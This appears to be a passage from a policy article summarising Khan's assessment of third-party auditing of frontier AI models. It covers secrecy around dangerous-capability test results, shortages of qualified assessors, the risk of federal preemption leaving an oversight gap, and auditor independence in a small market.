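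Secrecy is a more serious objection to outside assessment for AI than for aircraft. The details of an angle-of-attack sensor are of little use to a criminal, but a successful test of a model's ability to design weapons may be dangerous to share. Every outside assessor could leak the results or have them stolen. Government testers might be able to compare a model's answers with classified information, but Khan notes that usable clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this do not yet exist.

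There may also be too few people to do the work. Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint relies on certified assessors and on measurement methods that nobody has developed yet. She worries that Congress could override the state laws quickly and then take years to build the replacement, leaving developers with less oversight than they have now. The EU code makes an exception for developers who cannot find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage too.

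A small market would make the problem from Gujarat worse. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. An auditor that worked equally for all of them would lose about a fifth of its income if one left, which gives it a strong reason not to deliver bad news. She suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent in a market this small. They would not have to please the developers, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that the developers are trying to hire.
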